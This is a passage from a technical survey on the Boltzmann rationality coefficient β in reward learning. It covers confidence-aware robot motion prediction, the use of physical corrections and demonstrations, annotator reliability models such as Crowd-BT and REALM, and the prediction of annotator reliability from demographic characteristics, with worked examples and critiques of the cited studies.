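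Eckstein and colleagues found that people's decision noise in one task predicts their decision noise in another, so there is better evidence for carrying over a ranking of people than for carrying over the estimates themselves. A researcher could use an earlier task to decide which annotators to check more closely, but should not expect the differences between annotators to stay the same size.

None of these studies tested directly whether an ordering of feedback types, such as comparisons being more reliable than demonstrations, carries over to another task. It may not, because a bias can affect one type and not another, as Ghosal and colleagues point out. Someone who misjudges how likely good outcomes are will plan a poor demonstration, but can still compare two finished routes correctly because the outcomes are already on the screen. In a task where every action has a certain result, this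 bias would not affect their demonstrations, so the gap between the two types would shrink or disappear. In the study with seven people, the awkward controls created much of the gap, and a better interface could have removed it.

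## Tracking the coefficient while a person moves near a robot

A robot working near people can estimate β from a person's movements as they happen, instead of reusing a value from an earlier task. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018) applies this method to a small drone that flies around someone walking through a room.

To avoid the person, the drone must predict where they will be over the next few seconds. Its model assumes that the person is trying to reach a known spot by the shortest route. The value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance left to the goal afterwards. For someone 5 m from the goal, a 1 m step towards it is worth −5, a sidestep about −6.1 and a step directly away −7. The person picks steps according to the Boltzmann choice model. Measuring rewards in metres fixes their scale, so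 β has units of inverse metres. The designer has to guess the goal, whereas in a calibration task the person is told where to go.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the drone considers three values of β and initially treats them as equally plausible. The person can step 1 m towards the goal, directly away from it, or to either side, and steps away.

| β | Step towards the goal | Each sidestep | Step away | Belief before | Belief after the step away |
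|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 33.3% | 75% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 7.5% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.997% | 0.002% | 0.0000002% | 33.3% | about 0% |

To get the last column, the drone multiplies each earlier belief by the probability of the step it observed, then divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1. For β = 0.1 this is 0.227 / (0.227 + 0.075), or 75%. After the step, the drone lowers its estimate of the chance that the person will move towards the goal next from 61% to 35%.

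The drone's belief in β = 10 has fallen below one in a hundred million. If the person had only stepped back to let someone pass, they would have to take nearly 30 steps towards the goal before β = 10 was again as plausible as β = 1. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief back towards an even split, so that old steps gradually lose their influence. If the drone replaced 10% of its belief with an even split before each new step, β = 10 would be the most plausible value again after three steps towards the goal.

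The real system uses about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Using more would slow down a calculation that has to run fast enough to track someone walking.

### How a low β keeps the robot away

To predict the person's position, the drone averages the step probabilities over its belief about β and repeats the calculation for each later moment. A high β puts nearly all the probability on the straight line to the goal, while a low β spreads it in every direction, so the region the person might occupy grows with each step.

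The drone rejects any path point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Suppose its planned path crosses a spot 1 m to the person's side. At β = 10, the chance that the person steps there is 0.002%, so the drone flies through. At any β below about 4.2, the chance is over 1%, so the drone has to go around or wait. After the step away in the example, the chance is about 23%.

Wind and inertia also push a drone off its planned path. Fisac and colleagues compute the farthest the drone's controller could let it stray and count a collision as possible if the person could touch any point within that margin. They estimate the risk of a whole path less strictly, using only its most dangerous moment. A path with two moments of 0.9% risk is therefore rated at 0.9% and accepted, although the combined risk could be as high as 1.8%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone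 replanning as new predictions arrive.

### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation in which a drone flew to a fixed destination. They compared a drone that estimated β with two that fixed it, one at 0.05 and one at 10.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well. In another room, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to people. In the last test, people walked to two goals the drone knew about and then back to their starting point, which it did not have as a goal. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

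These results support estimating β over fixing it at an extreme. The two fixed values differ by a factor of 200, and Fisac and colleagues did not test one in between, such as 1, which might have done nearly as well. They show the differences in box plots, report no significance tests, and do not explain why the drone with β = 0.05, which should have been the most cautious, came closer to people than the one that estimated β. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside for the drone. This matches the model's assumption that people ignore the drone, but the test could not show whether they do.

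### Purposeful people who look irrational

Jeon and colleagues describe β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues call it "model confidence", because in their setting a low value may reflect a poor model of a person who is acting sensibly. For example, the people who walked back to their starting point were as purposeful as before, but their goal was not on the robot's list of possible goals.

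In the worked example, suppose someone walks in a perfectly straight line to an unlisted door behind them. If the drone gave old steps as much weight as new ones, its belief in β = 0.1 would rise to 90% after two steps and 97% after three. The estimate fails for the same reason as it did with Chen and Liu's consistent gambler. A low β estimated this way is therefore not evidence that the person is careless, and a researcher should not use it to discount their answers to other questions.

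A high β can be misleading too. In the drone's reward, standing still is worth as much as walking straight to the goal, since a person who stays put covers no distance and has the same distance left. Someone who stops to read a message therefore fits the model perfectly. A person walking between two listed goals can also be hard to predict, since each step is nearly right for both. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) describes a case where the true goal lies midway between the listed ones, and the robot collides with the person. It proposes using the model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, then planning for all the likely ones without relying on their exact probabilities.

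The robot can also estimate the goal and β together by keeping a probability for every combination of the two. This helps when the person switches between goals already on the robot's list, but it cannot add new ones. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when β falls.

### Demonstrations to a robot arm

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a robot that is learning what a person wants. The robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of three features: smooth movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The person may care about something else, such as keeping the coffee away from their clothes. A robot with a fixed β would treat a demonstration of that preference as evidence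 about the laptop or the table.

Bobu and colleagues let the robot consider 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the sets of weights have the same length, which fixes the scale. After a demonstration, the robot updates the probability of each combination, much as the drone does after a step. If one set of weights explains the movement well, that set and a high β become probable. If none does, the probability spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

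Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. The most probable β was 100 for the best single demonstration but about 1 for all 12 combined, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was low, as intended.

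Two other tests were less successful. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot gave a high β to the wrong explanation. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The best possible score required lowering it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, as one normally would with a cup of coffee. Their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and it needed all 12 of them to identify the weights clearly.

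### Corrections during the movement

A person can also push the arm while it moves. The robot has to respond at once, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that estimates β without knowing the reward weights. They assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push that achieves this with little effort. All pushes that produce the same change in the features earn the same reward apart from their effort, so the weights cancel. The estimate is

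β = k / (2λ · [|u|² − |u*|²])

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same change, k is the number of joints (7 for this arm) and λ is the cost of effort. With λ = 1, an actual push of squared size 10 gives a β of 3.5 if the smallest possible push has squared size 9, and 0.5 if it has squared size 3. The cost of effort is the scale anchor, and doubling λ would halve every estimate.

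Suppose someone twists the robot's arm to hold the cup upright, and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. The twist may also lower the cup slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it as much. The twist is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so β is low.

The robot still needs a way to tell when β is too low. Bobu and colleagues had 12 other people correct one stated feature with each push. They computed β for each push with and without that feature in the robot's model, and the estimates were significantly higher with it (p = 0.0017). From these data, the robot calculates the probability that its features can explain a new push, and it changes its reward weights less when that probability is low. This step also makes the choice of λ harmless, as long as λ stays the same throughout.

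In the main study, another 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and tilted it in the other two. In one task of each kind, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept it fixed, without knowing how either worked.

When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to movements significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and the reward weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it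 what the person wanted.

The study's setup favoured the method because the researchers showed participants the movement they should teach, so everyone knew exactly what to correct. Ten of the 12 participants also had a technical background.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a low β doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the model of how people choose is wrong, and the example of the cup lowered gradually onto the table suggests that the two could easily be confused. The method also becomes less sensitive as the set of possible rewards grows, because a flexible reward function can explain almost any single input. Large neural-network reward models might therefore produce a high β even when the inferred reward is wrong, until there is enough varied input to reveal the error.

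### What later robots kept and replaced

Later papers used the belief over β in other settings. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) keeps a separate belief for each person. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the method to cars but defines β the other way round, so an infinite value means ignoring the prediction model.

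A robot also has to estimate β in time to act on it. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) compute the longest time a robot could need to learn a hidden property of a person. They tested this on a simulated car that turns left while another driver may go straight or turn. The hidden property was the driver's goal, but the same analysis can apply to β. A car that assumed it would know the goal after 0.33 seconds, and initially favoured the wrong one, overlapped the other car by 1.55 m on average. A car that allowed for the worst-case learning time kept 0.54 m away.

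In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep the central idea of Fisac and colleagues, with a joint belief over β and a list of possible goals. They speed it up by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which produces a new forecast for one person about 125 times a second. Their wheeled robot moved among up to five people who were walking to changing goals.

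In the tests, low confidence made the robot too cautious when several people were present, because the predicted regions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out predictions of fast movement for anyone standing still. The robot also had near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They did not compare the estimated β with a fixed one, so the study shows that the method can run in a crowd but not how much estimating β contributes. People also adjusted their paths to the robot, which the model does not account for.

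If a person steps aside to let a robot pass, the step does not fit the robot's model of the person, so β falls and the robot retreats from space the person has just cleared. This is a reason to replace β with a more specific estimate. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, argue that prediction errors do not always mean danger. They train a neural network to estimate whether each pedestrian is reacting to the robot, and the robot moves more boldly near those who are.

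In simulation, the network correctly identified whether a pedestrian was reactive 84.8% of the time, against 72.2% for a Bayesian method that was given each pedestrian's goal. Both methods estimate whether people react, so the comparison does not test β tracking itself. In the three scenarios that mixed reactive and unreactive pedestrians, the network reduced collisions from 6.6% to 4.9% of runs. However, the simulated pedestrians followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the network's accuracy, averaged over the two types of pedestrian, was 73.0%, against 68.8% for the Bayesian method.

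Other recent papers keep the Bayesian update or the Boltzmann formula but change what the robot estimates. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) tracks each pedestrian's personality, which it assumes stays constant. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies the formula to the pedestrian's guess about where the robot is going. Its coefficient corresponds to 1/β and represents inattention, so a pedestrian who is texting has a high value and learns little from watching the robot move.

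## Comparing the reliability of several trainers who share one reward

When trainers share one reward, dividing one trainer's log-odds by another's gives the ratio of their coefficients, so one trainer's β can set the scale for the others. Suppose Ana prefers option x to option y 90% of the time and Ben prefers it 75% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so Ana's β is twice Ben's.

A developer who needs the actual β values as well as their ratios could estimate Ana's β with a calibration task, then use the ratio to calculate Ben's. This assumes that Ana is as careful in the real task as in the calibration.

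### What a ratio requires

Estimating the ratio precisely takes many answers. With 100 answers each, the 95% interval for the ratio of Ana's coefficient to Ben's runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. Many annotators answer a given question only once, which is one reason some methods predict reliability from personal characteristics instead. The options x and y must also differ in value, because when they are almost equally good, both trainers' log-odds are near zero and the ratio is hard to estimate.

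*Active teacher selection for reward learning* proves that estimates from the same pair of options share one scale, and tests this on two simulated trainers whose β values are 0.01 and 1. With the larger estimate set to 1, the paper reports a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 runs and calls the procedure accurate. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.25, which is 25 times the noisier trainer's β. That is precise enough to tell a good trainer from a nearly random one, but not to show that their β values differ by a factor of 100.

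Trainers do not have to answer identical questions. If Ana compares x with y and y with z, her two log-odds add up to the log-odds she would show for x against z, and a developer can compare that sum with Ben's answers on x and z. But their questions must be linked in some such way. In the earlier example of three answers worth 0, 1 and 2, careful annotators compared A with B, careless ones compared C with B, and the ranking came out wrong. Joint fitting would not correct the ranking, because a ratio of 1 between the two groups' rationality coefficients fits those data as well as the true ratio of 10.

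A single shared question would make the two groups' reliability comparable. If the careless annotators also compared A with B, they would choose A 57% of the time, against 95% for the careful ones. Those are log-odds of 0.3 and 3, so the ratio is 10. The careless annotators' log-odds are then 0.6 for C over B and 0.3 for A over B, which puts C first. However, estimating the ratio takes many answers when annotators are careless, because measuring log-odds of 0.3 to within 20% requires about 1,100.

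### Fitting the ratios and the rewards together

With many options and trainers, estimating the rewards and every trainer's β together is more efficient. Yamagata et al. do this with a Boltzmann choice model in which each trainer has a separate β and all share the same rewards.

A simple way to fit such a model is to set every β to 1 and fit the rewards, then hold the rewards fixed and fit each trainer's β as in a calibration task. The developer then refits the rewards with the new β values and keeps alternating until the estimates stop changing. Ana and Ben together pick x 82.5% of the time, which gives a reward difference of 1.55. Dividing each trainer's log-odds by 1.55 gives coefficients of 1.42 for Ana and 0.71 for Ben. Their ratio is already 2, and another round changes nothing. With more data the process takes longer and can stall, because β and reward multiply each other and the likelihood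 may have more than one peak.

Yamagata et al. also analyse how assuming that all trainers are equally rational affects the estimated rewards. If reliable and unreliable trainers see different pairs, the ranking can be wrong, as in the example above. If everyone answers every question, the ranking becomes correct with enough answers, but the method needs more of them than necessary. When reward differences are small, the most precise estimate weights each answer in proportion to the trainer's β. With one trainer at β = 1 and nine at 0.1, weighting all answers equally takes about three times as many answers to reach the same precision.

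The reported experiments use an action-advice setting, in which an agent builds its policy from the learned rewards. Joint estimation performed better in these experiments. The size of any advantage depends on how much the trainers' β values differ, because the methods are equivalent when every β is the same.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the same model to crowdworkers and lets β range from −1 to 1. A spammer who clicks at random has a β of 0, and an adversarial worker, who tends to choose the worse item, has a negative β. This range does not fix the scale of β, because halving every β and doubling every reward keeps β within the range and leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged.

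Their algorithm replaces the logistic curve with a series of easier least-squares problems. It adds an auxiliary variable for each comparison, called a Pólya-Gamma variable after its distribution, which gives the comparison a weight and a target for its log-odds. If the current estimates put the chosen item's log-odds at 0, the weight is 0.25 and the target is 2. At log-odds of 3, the weight is 0.15 and the target is 3.3. The algorithm looks for coefficients and rewards whose products come closest to the targets, then recomputes the weights and targets and repeats.

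The products form a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, and every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards. Recovering such a table from partial measurements is called rank-1 matrix sensing. Shejole and colleagues use results on this problem to prove that their algorithm converges under certain conditions. They report that it outperformed several other methods on real and synthetic data and was robust to spammers and adversarial workers.

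### Reliability as a chance of agreeing

A low β is not the only way to describe an unreliable worker. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise ranking aggregation in a crowdsourced setting*, give each worker a probability η of agreeing with the true ordering. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that x beats y, the worker picks x with probability

η · p + (1 − η) · (1 − p)

This model is known as Crowd-BT. A worker with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η below 0.5 tends to answer backwards. When η is above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to giving each worker a lapse rate of 2(1 − η). The 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for everyone corresponds to an η of 0.95.

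The two descriptions of carelessness predict different mistakes, even though both careless workers in the table pick the better option 62% of the time when the reward difference is 1.

| Reward difference | Reliable worker (β = 1, η = 1) | Careless worker with β = 0.5 | Careless worker with η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
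| 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 76.4% |

A low η, like any lapse rate, causes mistakes even on easy questions. The reliable worker's log-odds are twice the low-β worker's in every row. They are twice the low-η worker's at a difference of 1 but about five times at a difference of 6, so no single ratio describes the low-η worker. A developer can check which kind of worker they have by computing the ratio separately for easy and hard pairs. If it changes a lot, a separate β for each person is the wrong model.

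### Mixing weights in language-model training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn one reliability number for each annotator while fine-tuning a language model on labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack. If there are K possible labels, an annotator with reliability w gives label y with probability

w · (the network's probability of y) + (1 − w) / K

Training adjusts the network and every w together, and the only information it requires about the trainers is who gave each label. The paper writes w as β, but w is a mixing weight, the share of answers that are not random guesses (one minus the lapse rate). Unlike a rationality coefficient, it does not multiply a reward and cannot exceed 1. With two labels, it equals 2η − 1 in Crowd-BT.

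To test whether the learned weights recover known reliabilities, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on five question-answering datasets. Each annotator gave the right answer with a fixed probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. They tried three combinations of these probabilities on each dataset, and the weights ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen cases.

The sizes of the weights were less accurate. The paper compares them directly with the annotators' accuracies and finds the weights of unreliable annotators too low. Some of that gap arises because random guesses are sometimes right, so an annotator's accuracy can exceed their weight. If the network's answers are right, an annotator with weight w is right with probability w + (1 − w)/K. With four options, an accuracy of 0.9 implies a weight of 0.87, and an accuracy of 0.5 implies 0.33. An accuracy of 0.1 is worse than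 guessing, which no weight can represent, so the closest weight is 0. The table shows the weights implied by this formula next to the learned ones, for the combination with one annotator of each kind.

| Dataset | Options | Implied weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88, 0.38, 0 | 0.89, 0.39, 0.02 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.82, 0.33, 0.02 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.21 |
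| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85, 0.25, 0 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.00 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 |

On RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, the learned weights are almost exactly right. On ARC and PubMedQA, they make the annotator who was right half the time look far too reliable. The worst result for the reliable annotator is on PIQA, where the weight should be 0.8 but came out between 0.28 and 0.44 across the three combinations. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the network's predictions are hardest to tell apart from random guesses when there are two labels, so the data only weakly identify the weights. This is a serious limitation for reward learning, because comparing two answers is a task with two labels.

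When there are only two possible labels, a network can also fit the data by learning to reverse every answer. With annotator accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, such a network would agree with two of the three annotators 90% of the time, so the reversed answers fit the labels better than the correct ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model on these PIQA labels gave 26% accuracy on test questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. REALM reached 76%, presumably because the language model's earlier training let it start closer to the right answers.

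A test on OpenBookQA supports this explanation. All three annotators labelled every question, again with accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates from the labels alone, led to an accuracy of 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. REALM reached 56.6%. When annotators share a right answer, their labels can show which of them agree, but identifying which group is right requires other information.

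In most of the simulations, each question had only one annotator. The annotators could still be compared because the network treated similar questions alike. A reward model could similarly allow comparisons between annotators who judged different answers. These comparisons become less trustworthy if the network memorises its training labels. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained ten times longer on ARC, the reliable annotator's weight rose to 1.00, above the 0.87 that the formula implies. The network had probably learned that annotator's mistakes, so none of the annotator's labels were attributed to guessing.

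REALM also helped with real crowdworkers. On Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment, the middle-sized model reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On three datasets with workers of very uneven quality, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, which exaggerates the differences between people, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary crowd. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

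### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows each trainer's β can use it to choose who answers the next question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable trainer is often not the best choice. Answers from someone who never makes a mistake show which option is better but not by how much, whereas occasional mistakes suggest that the gap is small. As with estimating β, an answer reveals most about the size of a reward difference when the trainer has about a 92% chance of being right. For a difference of 1, that means a β of 2.4, and an answer from a trainer with a β of 10 carries about a hundredth as much information.

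The algorithm draws two items at random. For each trainer, it computes how each possible answer would change its reward estimate and averages the remaining error over those answers. It then queries the trainer for whom this average is lowest. Early on, when it is unclear which features are good or bad, it queries trainers with a high β. Later it queries noisier ones to learn how much each feature matters.

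In a simulation about recommending restaurants, Barnett and colleagues used 21 trainers with β values from 0 to 4 and asked 100 questions. Their method learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable trainer, picking one at random or always asking the one with β = 1. The scale of the rewards explains part of this advantage. Scores for cleanliness and spiciness ran from 1 to 10, and the weights on them from −10 to 10, so a typical reward difference was about 30. Even a trainer with a β of 0.2 would pick the better restaurant 99.8% of the time at that difference. The most reliable trainers almost always picked the better restaurant, so their answers gave little information about how much better it was. This problem is probably rarer when people compare essays or chatbot answers.

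Barnett and colleagues assume that every trainer's β is known, but knowing the ratios between the trainers' β values would be enough if the developer stated the prior on rewards in units of one trainer's β.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* extends the idea to trainers who charge different prices, and also decides when an answer is worth the price. In its main simulation, a program consults professors with a β of 0, 0.01 and 50 to recommend conferences to a student. The program made better recommendations when it chose which professor to consult than when one was assigned at random. The paper argues that the professor with β = 0.01 can be more useful than the one with β = 50, because how often a professor makes mistakes shows how much the options differ. But measuring a difference in relevance to within 1 point would take about 40,000 answers from the professor with β = 0.01,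 and the runs lasted 1,000 steps, so the improvement probably came from avoiding the two professors who answered almost at random.

Learning from mistakes also depends on using the right choice model. The low-η worker in the table above picks the better option 76.4% of the time when the difference is 6. An algorithm that assumes this worker has a β of 0.5 would infer a difference of only 2.3.

### Trainers who want different things

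All these methods assume that the trainers share one reward. If they do not, a careful person with unusual preferences looks like a careless one. Suppose Carla has a β of 3 and every reward difference is 1. Her preferences match the group's on three quarters of the pairs and are the opposite on the rest. She picks the group's favourite 95% of the time on the first set and 5% of the time on the second, or 73% overall. A model with one shared reward estimates her β as about 1, a third of the true value, and so gives her answers too little weight. The trainers who supply most of the answers largely determine the shared reward, and everyone else's disagreement with them counts as noise. Someone who sincerely wants the opposite of the group would get a negative β, like an adversarial worker.

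*Active teacher selection for reward learning* leaves differences in values aside, but warns that estimates of rationality could correlate with education or cultural background. A system that relied on biased estimates would consult some groups less often. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found evidence of a similar problem in data filtering, where methods for removing spammers from subjective labelling tasks often removed annotators who disagreed with the group instead. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Most real spammers gave answers with a distribution similar to that of good annotators, so disagreement was a poor sign of spam.

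Trainers' answers can help to separate carelessness from different values. A low β shrinks a person's log-odds by the same factor on every pair, so a careless trainer's choice probabilities are close to 50% throughout. Carla's log-odds are 3 on some pairs and −3 on others, so her answers don't fit that pattern. Three options and two trainers give six log-odds and three unknowns (two reward differences and one ratio), which leaves three log-odds that can reveal a bad fit.

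Few annotators answer the same pair often enough for this, but a developer can group pairs by a feature, such as whether the group prefers the longer answer. If Carla likes brevity, she will agree with the group on one set of pairs and disagree on the other. The developer can also fit a separate reward for Carla. If it predicts her answers to new questions much better than the shared reward does, her low β reflected her different preferences.

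A specialist can fail the same checks even when they share the other trainers' reward. Someone who judges medical answers carefully and poems carelessly has one reliability ratio for medicine and another for poetry. Ghiasvand and colleagues address this by learning a separate weight for each annotator on each task. In simulations with three tasks, their method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in every configuration they tried. The method requires knowing in advance which task each question belongs to, and within a task it still treats a difference in values as unreliability.

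## Predicting reliability from who the annotator is

Estimating a separate β for each annotator takes many answers per person, and large preference datasets rarely contain enough. PRISM, for example, yields about 28 comparisons per annotator. Even with known rewards and questions of ideal difficulty, an estimate from 28 answers would have a standard error of more than a quarter of β.

One solution is to pool data from similar people. In their 2025 paper on uncertainty in reward learning, Liu and colleagues predict β from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Their method needs no repeated questions and gives a β even for someone who has not answered anything yet.

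### β as a sum of characteristics

Liu and colleagues assume that all annotators share one reward function and differ only in β. Economists call this a scale heterogeneity model. The formula for β is

β = x₁ + γ₂ · x₂ + γ₃ · x₃ + …

Each x describes the annotator, usually as 1 if they belong to a category and 0 if they don't. Each γ is a learned weight. The term x₁ has no γ because Liu and colleagues fix its weight at 1, which anchors the scale.

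Suppose x₁ is 1 for everyone and x₂ is 1 only for people who know language models well. On one pair of answers, people who don't know the models well choose the better answer with log-odds of 0.8, and people who do choose it with log-odds of 1.2. The weight of x₁ is fixed at 1, so the first group has a β of 1 and the reward difference is 0.8. The second group's β is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, so γ₂ is 0.5. If the weight of x₁ were also free, the choices would not determine the scale of β or the rewards.

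The anchor can also be a characteristic that only some people have, but this is riskier. Suppose the anchor is fluent English, which adds 0.1 to β, while knowing the models adds 0.5. Fixing the weight of fluency at 1 multiplies both weights by ten and divides the rewards by ten. Every estimate then depends on how precisely the small effect of fluency can be measured. If fluent speakers were slightly noisier, with a true weight of −0.1, fixing it at +1 would reverse the sign of every reward.

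The anchor must also provide information that the other characteristics do not. Everyone belongs to exactly one age band, so if the formula has a free weight for every band, those weights can together act as a constant term. The algorithm could then double everyone's β by changing the free weights, and the anchor would no longer fix the scale. Liu and colleagues state the requirement only as the anchor not being zero for everyone. That condition is too weak on its own, but a later assumption behind their confidence intervals rules out this case.

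### Fitting the weights

Liu and colleagues alternate between the rewards and β, much as in the example of Ana and Ben, but they take many small steps instead of solving fully for one before turning to the other. Each step moves either the reward weights or the weights for β in the direction that makes the answers more probable. The algorithm in the main text omits the anchor, which the supplement's formulas include, so implementing it as printed would leave the scale undetermined.

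They prove that this procedure approaches the true values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of weights do not interact too strongly. Part of the error shrinks by a constant factor with each round. The rest halves when the number of answers quadruples. The theorem does not cover how to find a good starting point.

The final estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true values, which gives confidence intervals for the rewards and for each γ. The reward intervals account for uncertainty in β, so they are wider than they would be if β were known. In simulations with 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for the weights contained the true value 95.2% of the time. Those simulations had only five unknown weights, yet the intervals extended about 0.63 to either side on average, which is more than any of the true weights (0.25 to 0.5).

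### What the PRISM data showed

For their main application, Liu and colleagues used only the first exchange of each PRISM conversation. Annotators had scored several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons by treating the higher-scored answer as preferred. They described each answer by 2,048 features from a pretrained language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and modeled the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The table shows some of the weights for β.

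| Characteristic | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 45–54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Education: "other" | −0.050 | −0.060 to −0.041 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

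Older annotators and those with some knowledge of the models appear more reliable. Liu and colleagues conclude that annotators differ substantially and that training should account for these differences.

The size of these effects depends on the anchor, which is the first item in Liu and colleagues' list of characteristics. They do not say what that item is. If it equals 1 for everyone, a baseline annotator has a β of 1 and one aged 55–64 has a β of 1.28. For two answers whose rewards differ by 1, that difference in β raises the chance of picking the better answer from 73% to 78%. If the anchor is a category such as one gender, its members' β exceeds that of otherwise identical people by 1, which is more than all the positive weights in the paper's table could add together. The paper does not mention such a striking difference.

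The confidence intervals also look too narrow. Training used about 33,800 comparisons. If a fifth of them came from people aged 35–44 and the two answers typically differed by 1 in reward, the interval for that age group would have to extend at least 0.048 to either side, even if every other weight were known. The reported interval extends about 0.005. An interval that narrow would require typical reward differences of around ten or more, but the four rewards that Liu and colleagues print lie between −0.1 and 1.4.

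The intervals also treat the comparisons as independent, although each person supplied about 28 of them. If the age group contained 300 people whose β varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 for reasons unrelated to age, their average β would be uncertain by about ±0.03, however many questions each person answered. The larger effects may well be ranked correctly, but the 0.009 effect for fluency is not distinguishable from zero on this evidence.

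### Whether the weights improve the reward

Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The usual rule picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. Their pessimistic rule instead picks the answer whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, which avoids answers that look good only because the estimate is uncertain.

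They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the chosen answers. The table gives the average score.

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic rule scored higher at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also applied it to three variants of best-of-N, and across all four versions it scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. They report no standard errors for these scores. Under both rules, choosing among 128 answers gave worse results than choosing among 40, probably because the reward model's mistakes outweighed the benefit of having more answers to choose from.

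Both rules used the same reward model, with β predicted from characteristics, so the experiment measures the value of the confidence intervals but not the value of letting β vary. To measure the latter, the researchers would have to fit a second reward model with one β for everyone and compare how well the two models predict the answers of people left out of the training. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test on real data. The researchers set aside 20% of the comparisons but used them to tune the training.

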